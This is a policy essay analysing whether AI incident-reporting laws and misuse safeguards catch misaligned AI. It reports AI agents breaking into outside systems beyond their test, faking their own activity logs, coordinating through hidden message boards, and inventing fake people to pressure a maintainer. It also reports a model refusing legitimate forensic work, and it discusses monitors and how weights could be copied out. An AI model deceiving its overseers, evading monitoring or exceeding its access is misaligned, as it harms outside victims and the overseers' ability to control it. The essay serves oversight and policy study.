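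Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting agents based on Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behavior emerged only after that review, while Anthropic was monitoring the model in internal use. A day is too short to test what an agent does over long jobs with network access. The institute still wants tests before deployment but would put more weight on gradual rollouts, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may continue.

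The government could start its 30 days when a company first uses a model internally. That would catch some problems earlier, but OpenAI was training several research models at once in May and June, and a month's wait for each would slow research considerably. Continuous monitoring would cause less delay. OpenAI now requires it for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and a law could require the same of other developers. Supporters of such a law would have to justify it mainly by the risk of misalignment, because outsiders can rarely misuse an unreleased model.

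## Whether incident-reporting rules catch misaligned behaviour

Even when a company monitors continuously, officials learn what it finds only if the company tells them. California has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious test of that requirement, and state officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it. The law explicitly mentions loss of control, so legislators had clearly thought about more than hackers and terrorists. But for nearly every kind of incident on the law's list, developers have to report only if someone has suffered serious harm.

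### What counts as an incident in California

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
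4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The clause on weights works badly as a warning because the duty to report begins only when someone dies or is injured. If thieves copied a model in January and used it in September to attack a hospital's computers, harming patients, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause until September, and even then it might not know that its stolen model was involved. The same clause seems to cover a model that copies its own weights to an outside server, and the developer would again have no duty to report until someone was killed or injured.

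The act defines harm as catastrophic only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, not counting falls in a company's share price. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the government and the public would already know about a disaster of this size.

A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, but property damage below the catastrophic level never triggers that duty by itself. If a runaway agent destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody, its developer wouldn't have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer. The act doesn't define loss of control, which leaves the term open to interpretation. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a hearing on 10 August, John Lindsay of OpenAI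 told legislators that the term has technical and legal meanings, and wouldn't classify the Hugging Face break-in until the company had finished investigating.

Deception is the only reportable incident that doesn't require harm, so it matters most for misalignment. However, it counts only if the model deceives its own developer. Mythos 5 deceived an outsider when it invented fake people to pressure a software maintainer, so the clause probably didn't apply.

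Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a failure to report, but only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine if they fail to.

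### How the definition shrank

The bill's definition was much wider when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in July 2025 than when Governor Newsom signed it that September.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Any unauthorised access, change or copying | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
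| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Outside tests designed to elicit it | Same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or over $1 billion |
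| Cyberattacks that can count as catastrophic | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |

The only change in the table that widened the law was the lower casualty figure. In a second analysis in September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill's supporters had made the cuts to "address opposition concerns". The committee's list of changes includes limiting some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

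These changes came late. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records that the committee had to hear the bill again on 11 September because legislators had substantially amended it on the Assembly floor. The chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes apiece. Even the bill's supporters described it loosely. A press release on the California Senate website says that companies would have to report "loss of model control", but does not mention injury.

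The amendments weakened the law against misuse as well as misalignment. As it stood in July, the law would have covered a model that merely helped a person carry out a huge cyberattack. A legislature that cared only about misuse would have fought to keep that provision.

The act's chapter on whistleblowers keeps a wider definition, under which a theft of weights counts even if it causes only property damage. Employees who manage that risk therefore get whistleblower protection, although their company wouldn't have to report such a theft.

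### Applying the law to the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. Writing that month, Arnold and Llerena ruled out three of the four kinds of incident because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They doubted that the break-in met all the conditions for the fourth kind, deception.

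They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research later found that they had. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly plain way to deceive a developer and subvert its monitoring, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.

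The exception for tests probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's incident. Pho describes the duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the act exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking within a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exception, since nothing suggests that the test's designers planned for an attack on a real company.

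The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They add that better hacking skills make the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI. But the act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents had just carried out a small attack of this kind. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the condition was met, and it was a closer call than California's officials suggested.

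At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then listed the thresholds as she understood them, including 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars. Neither mentioned deception in that exchange. Snow spoke before the outside investigators published their findings in late August. In September a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to force AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception clause didn't apply to this incident.

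The developer has to make this judgement first, and it has obvious reasons to decide that an incident doesn't qualify. Arnold and Llerena complain that the law has the order wrong, because officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the risk has grown, until they have the details a report is supposed to contain.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A summary might mention agents that had broken out, but the act sets no minimum standard for the assessment behind it. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company in this position has a reason to assess less. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal, and was told only that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents.

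### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because "multiple state pathways" could trigger the bill. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after critics, including leaders at OpenAI, opposed it.

Wiener is probably right about reporting. The vetoed bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An incident could qualify if a model raised that risk by acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. Nobody had to be hurt, and the model didn't have to deceive anyone. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe, much as it could under SB 53, but that would have been its main defence instead of one of several.

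A report after the break-in wouldn't have prevented it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that SB 1047 could also have led to mandatory audits and extra measures against loss of control. That might have helped, depending on whether auditors would have looked at OpenAI's test environment and noticed the weakness. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and restarted the tests anyway.

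Newsom's office answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the state technology department's yearly recommendations for updating the law cover which models and developers it applies to, not what counts as a critical safety incident. Legislators would have to change that definition on their own initiative.

### Why a harm requirement suits misuse better

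The break-in is poor evidence that rules written for misuse fail to cover misalignment, because SB 53 explicitly covers loss of control and deception. The senators' 2024 bill, which excluded both, would be a much better example.

SB 53 also misses serious misuse. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing about a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's model to spy on 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, shut it down and told the victims. The company would probably have no duty to report the same campaign to California today, because people directed it and nobody was injured.

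Even so, requiring reports only when an incident causes harm loses more information about misalignment than about misuse. The victim of a cyberattack can call the police, and the firm that repairs the damage may recognise the attacker's methods from other cases, so officials learn about many attacks without help from an AI developer. When an agent misbehaves inside the company that built it, the developer may be the only one who knows. Hugging Face happened to notice its intruder and say so publicly. But Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI to autonomous agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

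Misalignment has also produced many more warnings than injuries so far. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so, which covers both. Suppose developers have 50 serious incidents in a year, each with a 1% chance of injuring someone. A law that covers only injuries would have about a 60% chance of producing no reports that year. A law that also covers near misses would produce 50, and officials could see whether the same weakness kept appearing.

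OpenAI's timeline suggests that a rule requiring reports on near misses might have helped. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents had been leaving each other messages or reaching the internet. If California had required a report within 15 days, it would have been due around the middle of June, about three weeks before the company restarted its hacking tests. The state might have done nothing with the report, since SB 53 doesn't let the emergency office halt a test. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and someone senior would probably have had to approve it, which might have alerted the leaders who restarted the tests without knowing about the agents' message board.

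Evidence on misuse can justify part of a duty to report near misses, because police and security firms learn from failed attacks as well as successful ones. This reasoning doesn't extend easily to an agent that fakes its logs inside a company, where there is no criminal to catch. A duty to report only incidents that cause injury has low coverage, and raising that coverage requires an argument about misalignment.

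### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena. Both laws would therefore have raised the same doubts about the Hugging Face break-in. They take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. A shorter deadline doesn't help if the developer decides that the incident doesn't qualify.

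Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who reviewed a developer's monitoring records could find near misses that the company had no duty to report, though this might happen a year after the event.

California's emergency office and attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. But Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict officials' ability to share companies' assessments of internal use, which may be the best source of information on unreleased models. They expect federal agencies to take the lead on threats to national security, so a report that stays in a state office may never reach the people able to act on it.

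The European duty fits the break-in better because the code of practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even when nobody gets hurt. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Brando Benifei complained that the EU found out from a blog post, but the two accounts could both be true if the notice came after the company's public statement.

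GovAI finds two gaps in the European system: it doesn't require an independent outside investigation, and it doesn't require developers to routinely share what they learn with each other. A third gap is that near misses alone don't start the reporting deadlines. If OpenAI's agents had reached the internet but been stopped before attacking anyone, the company would probably have faced no European reporting deadline.

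### Proposals to close the gap

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls the company the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for possible serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

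The word "could" improves OpenAI's definition because it would cover near misses. The rest of the definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but leaves out many other incidents. It would exclude the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, because no third party was involved. It would also exclude a model sabotaging safety research or resisting being shut down. These internal incidents are the hardest for outsiders to discover, and the definition would let companies keep them private.

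GovAI's brief, published on 18 September, goes much further. It makes seven recommendations:

- Require developers to report near misses.
- Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
- Specify what data developers must preserve.
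- Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties.
- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would help most with misalignment. SB 53 doesn't exempt internal use, and its reporting form includes a question about it. But the act defines a frontier model by the computation already used to train it, so a model that misbehaves early in training may not count as one yet.

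The summer's events also support several of the others. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public had to wait five days to learn whose agent it was. Investigators would surely have wanted to read the agents' first message board, which OpenAI had accidentally erased. A rule on preserving data could have prevented the erasure if anyone had realised in time that the board was evidence.

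OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and it set the terms. According to Mission Local, the investigators could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They still learned a great deal about the agents, but in an investigation required by law they could also have asked what the company knew in May and why it carried on.

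The best evidence for sharing lessons comes from Anthropic. Guru told legislators that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its test logs. He said the company found three cases of its models getting into real organisations' systems, though Anthropic later counted four. Anthropic might never have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet, as California's officials believed OpenAI was entitled to do.

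Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced skill in biology or hacking, or a security failure. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either. This avoids long arguments about whether an agent intended to deceive anyone. It also suits the misuse-first strategy, since a single duty would cover both a model that helps a terrorist and one that breaks out of a test. The industry already groups these dangers together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that managing biological and cyber misuse, autonomous action and loss of control requires timely notice to the right people.

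### Cost and over-reporting

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected even to the narrow duty in SB 53. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the full Assembly, they argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million penalty is too much for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes before facing a penalty.

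The complaint about timing isn't very persuasive as the law stands, because the first report needs only a brief description and the developer can amend it later. It would be stronger against the detailed reports that Arnold and Llerena want, which would cover how an agent escaped, what prompts it had and how long the company took to notice. They suggest asking for a simple notice first and the full account once the company has dealt with the problem. Less urgent incidents could go into a periodic report.

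The business groups also raised a reasonable concern about security. Their letter warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries of internal-use risks from the state. A detailed account of how agents got out of a test environment would be an even more attractive target. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but this doesn't protect them from hackers.

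Running the system is cheap by comparison. The Assembly's analysis puts the emergency office's ongoing costs at perhaps a few million dollars a year, mostly for staff. This covers reviewing both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries.

A duty to report near misses could greatly increase the office's workload. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or about 5.2 million a year. If one flag in 10,000 were a near miss worth reporting, the office would receive 520 reports a year, which one official could handle at four hours each. If the law were vague and cautious lawyers reported one flag in 100, there would be 52,000 reports. The office would then need about 100 people to read the reports from a single company, and important warnings could easily go unread.

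Careful wording can prevent most of this. A law might cover an agent that gets past a security barrier or tampers with its logs, and leave out one that only tries to open a file it isn't allowed to read. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the list over time, so that companies could stop reporting events that are already well understood. Legislators would have to trust the agency not to drop something important, but otherwise they would have to pass a new law whenever models misbehaved in a new way.

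The risk of too few reports may be harder to address. A company that expects trouble over every near miss can report fewer of them by monitoring less, and its own monitors are often the only way to find out what its agents did. This is the argument for GovAI's safe harbours. American aviation has had a similar safe harbour since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless there was an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI might have protected OpenAI if it had reported the agents' messages in May, without excusing the attack on Hugging Face in July.

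## Security, access limits and refusals

A failed test or a report about an escaped agent reduces risk only if someone acts on it, usually by adding or strengthening a safeguard. Companies built many of their safeguards because of misuse, so how much these protect against misalignment depends on which adversary the designers had in mind.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse, where "The user is an adversary", from misalignment, where "The AI is an adversary". It does so because defences against bad people differ a good deal from defences against bad AI systems. Some cases need both kinds of defence, such as a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help it copy out its weights.

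### Protecting the weights

Weight security assumes a thief. In 2024 RAND published a report with five levels of security for model weights. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack them, by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to nation states, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. (Irregular is a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.)

MIRI told Romney's office that such measures would "at least initially" also hinder a model from copying itself out. It's easy to see why in a draft standard for RAND's highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, and physically limit how fast data can leave an enclave. (Thiergart was also one of the two contacts on MIRI's letter.)

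A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. If outbound data were limited to one megabit a second (an invented figure), copying the model out would take about six months, or about six and a half weeks if it were first compressed to a quarter of its size. The limit would slow the transfer equally whether a spy or the model started it.

Other parts of the draft work only against threats from people. It proposes sorting staff into five levels of trust and interviewing the most trusted ones and their references, which would not help with a model. Even the building standards depend on whether a company is worried only about theft or also about sabotage and autonomous models. Thiergart and colleagues think defences against states and against misaligned AI overlap substantially, but acknowledge that this first draft includes nothing specific to misaligned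 AI.

A bandwidth limit that delays the transfer of a two-terabyte file for months still lets a few lines of malicious code through in a fraction of a second. It also wouldn't stop a misaligned agent from staying where it is and sabotaging the company's research. Cutting off the network completely would give more protection. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet in July, but they found a way out, which is much harder without any connection.

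MIRI's "initially" matters because a model, unlike a thief, is already inside the company's systems, and companies keep giving it more to do. If agents write the code that staff approve to run beside the weights, the weights' protection depends partly on those agents. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies' security already lags behind the abilities of the models they use internally, which leaves the companies exposed to both thieves and the models themselves.

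Governments have long experience with untrustworthy insiders, but *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) finds that most American rules define an insider as a person. AI models now work on the Pentagon's classified networks without a monitoring programme comparable to the one for human insiders. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models in the settings where they will be used, monitor them continuously and cut off their access if they misbehave. They go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one human insiders pose. The threat of prison deters many people but doesn't apply to models, and all copies of a model share its flaws, whereas one clerk's disloyalty doesn't imply that a thousand others are disloyal.

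### Checking customers and filtering requests

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the industry's list of safeguards against biological misuse, includes several ways to control who uses a model. A company can ask for proof of identity, block users in sanctioned countries, or give a new model to a few researchers first. These measures are aimed at dishonest customers, who may get around a country block with software that hides their location.

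If the model is the adversary, checking the AI developer's customers achieves very little, because the customer using the model may be honest. Identity checks would do more good at other companies. A model that had copied itself out of the developer's systems would need somewhere to run, and would find it harder to rent servers from a firm that verified its customers. Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer, which would have been harder on a site that checked identities. But a law written to stop bioterrorists would probably require the AI developer to do the checks.

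Releasing a model gradually helps guard against both misuse and misalignment, because the developer sees how the model behaves before many people depend on it. However, this protection starts only once outsiders get access.

Filters scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can evade them by splitting a question into innocent-looking parts or spreading it across accounts. Filters can miss a misaligned model without any such evasion, because it can misbehave when nobody has asked it for anything dangerous. For example, a filter for weapons questions would not have flagged an incident OpenAI describes, in which a model noticed a missing resource during internal work and began logging into other machines for no good reason. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees.

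OpenAI has since built a monitor to watch its models' actions. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It still missed some, including the logins just described, which OpenAI judged to be low-severity. Given what happened in July, an agent that tries to log in to colleagues' machines seems worth catching. A company can reuse some of its filtering technology here, but it has to decide what counts as a misaligned action, collect examples, and run the monitor on internal work, where there are few malicious customers and preventing misuse therefore does less to justify the expense.

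Safeguards against misuse may slow the response to a misalignment incident. According to OffSeq's *The Safety Penalty*, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped in 2026, investigators asked a commercial model for help with the forensic work and it refused. OffSeq is summarising someone else's report, so the evidence is thin. The problem is still plausible, because analysing an attack requires asking many of the same questions as planning one.

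### Refusals and missing knowledge

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding it for similar answers. This training is designed to stop users from misusing the model, and even against them the results are patchy. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot test in which almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away cheaply, so MIRI advised the senators to treat a model intended for public download as if it had no safety training.

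Refusal training relies on the model itself as the safeguard, which is a problem when the model is the adversary. A model with hidden aims could refuse every question about nerve agents and still pursue those aims. But refusal training is the only safeguard discussed so far that tries to change how a model behaves, and that change might carry over to situations that don't involve misuse. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to attack Hugging Face on the grounds that it was wrong, though nobody has shown that this resulted from training against misuse.

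Research on jailbreaks is more clearly connected to misalignment. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compares jailbreaking to one AI system sending another a message that leads it to do something bad. This happened in July, when an agent that had stopped because it lacked authorisation resumed after another agent posted "GO". A model that resists manipulation by users may also resist manipulation by other models.

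Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. This guards against both misuse and misalignment, because a model can't give a malicious user knowledge it doesn't have, or use that knowledge itself if it is misaligned. The model might still infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless material, and removing dangerous biology also removes knowledge that is useful for vaccines. Few companies would remove programming skill, which the July agents relied on, because so many customers pay for it.

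One experimental idea in the Frontier Model Forum's list could make misalignment worse. Developers would teach a model false but plausible instructions for dangerous procedures, to mislead anyone who tried to follow them. The Forum worries that this could mislead honest researchers. It would also train the model to deceive people, which conflicts with the goal of preventing deception.

| Safeguard | Assumed adversary | If the model is the adversary |
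|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | A thief, including a disloyal employee | Hinders copying itself out, but not sabotage from inside |
| Checking customers | A dishonest user | Very little at the AI developer; more at cloud companies and websites |
| Filtering requests and answers | A user with a harmful request | Little, unless the company rebuilds the filter to watch actions |
| Training to refuse | A user with a harmful request | Uncertain, because it depends on what the model really learned |
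| Removing dangerous knowledge | A user who lacks that knowledge | Works for what is missing, but leaves skills such as hacking |

### Limiting what a system can reach

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) starts with the AI system instead of its user. Its authors, Stix and colleagues, reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to compare by severity and by how hard they would be to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

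- **Deviation** does limited harm and is easy to contain. In one example, an AI system deleted a database despite instructions not to modify the code.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a deviation, since it did little damage and people stopped it.

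Stix and colleagues would ideally base safeguards on what models can do and tend to do, but researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, at what level, or in what combination. So they focus on decisions deployers can make today. The first is where to use a system and for what. Software that transcribes old military documents is much less worrying than software that helps select targets. They treat critical infrastructure, military use and AI research as high-stakes settings, and would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

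The next decision is what the system can reach, such as the internet or an email account. The last is what it may do there. A system might be allowed to read a social media site but not to post on it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access and permissions its task requires, which is an old rule in computer security.

The rule would have helped AISI in July. Its agents needed the internet to download tools, but not to open accounts or submit code to strangers' projects. A connection that allowed only downloads from approved sites would probably have prevented Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer, even if the model still treated the maintainer as simulated.

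Preventing misuse would justify some of these limits, because a hacker who hijacks an agent with few permissions can't do much with it. But it wouldn't justify keeping a model out of a power station where the operators are honest and outsiders can't get in. It also wouldn't justify restricting what a research agent can change for a trusted engineer, or warning the engineer, as Stix and colleagues advise, that the agent might persuade people to give it more access. In these cases the misuse benefit, mM, is zero, so the limit is worth having only if aA alone exceeds C, and its supporters have to argue from misalignment.

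OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released, and extends to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around its overseers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. OpenAI had been working on misuse safeguards for years, but it made these changes after its own model had reached outside systems.

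Stix and colleagues expect such limits to weaken. Restrictions make an agent less useful, so companies and armies will be tempted to loosen them, and a more capable model might get around them or persuade people to grant it access. They also think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a malfunction could cause a loss of control, and that most paths from that state eventually end in loss of control.

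The word "eventually" in that claim assumes that the yearly risk stays high. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 1% a year, the chance over a century would be about 63%. If it started at 1% but halved every ten years as people learned from smaller failures, the total chance would never rise above about 18%. Stix and colleagues give good reasons to expect danger as models gain more freedom, but they don't show that the yearly risk will stay high.

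### Whether obedience helps malicious users

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider whether work on misalignment could increase misuse. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans at virtually every kind of mental work, but they think a milder version of the problem may apply to current systems.

A person who wants to use AI to seize power needs a system that follows instructions reliably through a long plan. A system with other aims would serve that person poorly. Alignment techniques make systems more predictable and easier to direct, so they can also make them more useful for seizing power.

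Some philosophers think this follows from the meaning of alignment, because an aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that a system aligned with everyone's interests wouldn't help one group harm another, and that a partly aligned system might be too disobedient to run a coup and still not try to take over. Whether the two aims conflict therefore depends on the techniques developers use.

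Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's main example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind those people prefer. Developers use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty are as useful to a terrorist as to anyone else, and a jailbreak or a little retraining can remove the harmlessness. The people who build the model can also use the same technique to give it worse aims, without needing a jailbreak. They note that the developers of a similar technique admitted in 2022 that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

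Guarding against misuse and guarding against misalignment conflict most over whether a system should let its developers change its aims. People who fear a loss of control want this, but such a system might let a thief or a dictator change its aims too. A system that resisted every change would be safer if someone stole or seized it, but more dangerous if its developers had made a mistake.

This argument has some merit. The Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations needed a model that would do most of the work as instructed. But companies would make their models follow instructions even if nobody worried about misalignment, because customers pay for it. Research on rarer failures, such as sabotage or faked logs, probably helps criminals much less.

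Some criminals can also tolerate a misaligned AI agent. A gang that will rob any company it can get into may not mind if its agent attacks the wrong one. Mythos 5's readiness to attack outsiders was a serious fault in AISI's test, but such a gang might have welcomed it. Training the model not to attack outsiders would reduce the risks from both misuse and misalignment.

Where the trade-off exists, m in the earlier inequality is negative. Suppose a training method cuts the expected loss from misalignment by $20 billion and raises the expected loss from misuse by $5 billion. The method is still worth using if it costs less than $15 billion. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise say that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse. But a campaigner who considered only misuse would have to oppose the method.

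They see less conflict in governance. Independent risk assessments, legal liability, identity checks by companies that rent out computing power, and less competition to build AGI first could each reduce one risk without obviously increasing the other. They are also hopeful about making models behave consistently under attack. These views are encouraging for the misuse-first strategy, at least for tests and reports. They are less sure about restricting downloadable models, because letting only a few people or organizations control powerful AI is also dangerous.

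### Weak and powerful misusers

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argues that people use the word misuse for two quite different threats. One is that AI could let weak groups do enormous harm that others can't easily prevent. Shlegeris gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made a serious attempt to produce biological weapons and failed. The other is that AI could give people who are already powerful far more power over everyone else. A president might use it to stage a coup, or the head of an AI company to become a dictator. (Others treat this as a risk separate from misuse, as *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) does.)

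Refusals and gaps in a model's knowledge defend against the cult. They do much less against the head of a company, who may be able to order a version of the model without these limits, or against a government that takes the model over. For these cases Shlegeris suggests transparency, so that a small group can't act unnoticed, and better security against insiders. Shlegeris also worries that people who work on the cult threat talk as if they were also solving the threat from company heads and governments, which could then get too little effort.

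In the discussion that followed, one person objected that the most dangerous people wouldn't have to steal a model, because they would have permission to use it. Another defended refusals, arguing that if the ordinary model won't help with a coup, the head of the company has to ask for an unrestricted one, and the company can make such models hard to get secretly.

Limits meant to stop weak misusers can strengthen powerful ones. If a government banned downloadable models to keep them away from terrorists, it would also deny them to opposition parties, journalists and small countries. The companies and agencies that still had the best models would then have a greater advantage over everyone else.

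*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes the strongest form of this objection, arguing that strict control of the world's AI chips could lead to permanent authoritarian rule. AI chips have so many uses that controlling them strictly would mean watching the people who use them. Supporters of strict control often compare chips to uranium, but a government can track uranium without watching what people do with the electricity it produces. The essay's author, who has advised the federal government on chip exports, still accepts some export controls and customer checks. The essay therefore objects to severe measures, and the tests and reporting duties in current laws are far milder.

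Some people argue that if AI ever lets almost anyone build a devastating weapon, someone will need enough power to stop them. The evidence on biology doesn't yet come close to justifying that much power. An official who takes the argument seriously should also want strong checks on whoever holds it.

Checks of this kind also help against misaligned models. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, which would obstruct both an ambitious executive and an AI agent with that executive's password. Logs that no single person or program can alter would also help against both, as would outside auditors who can see how a company uses its own models. The danger of powerful people misusing AI is therefore a better argument than the danger of terrorists doing so for measures that also guard against misalignment. It may be harder to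 persuade politicians with this argument, because they are among the people the law would be meant to restrain.
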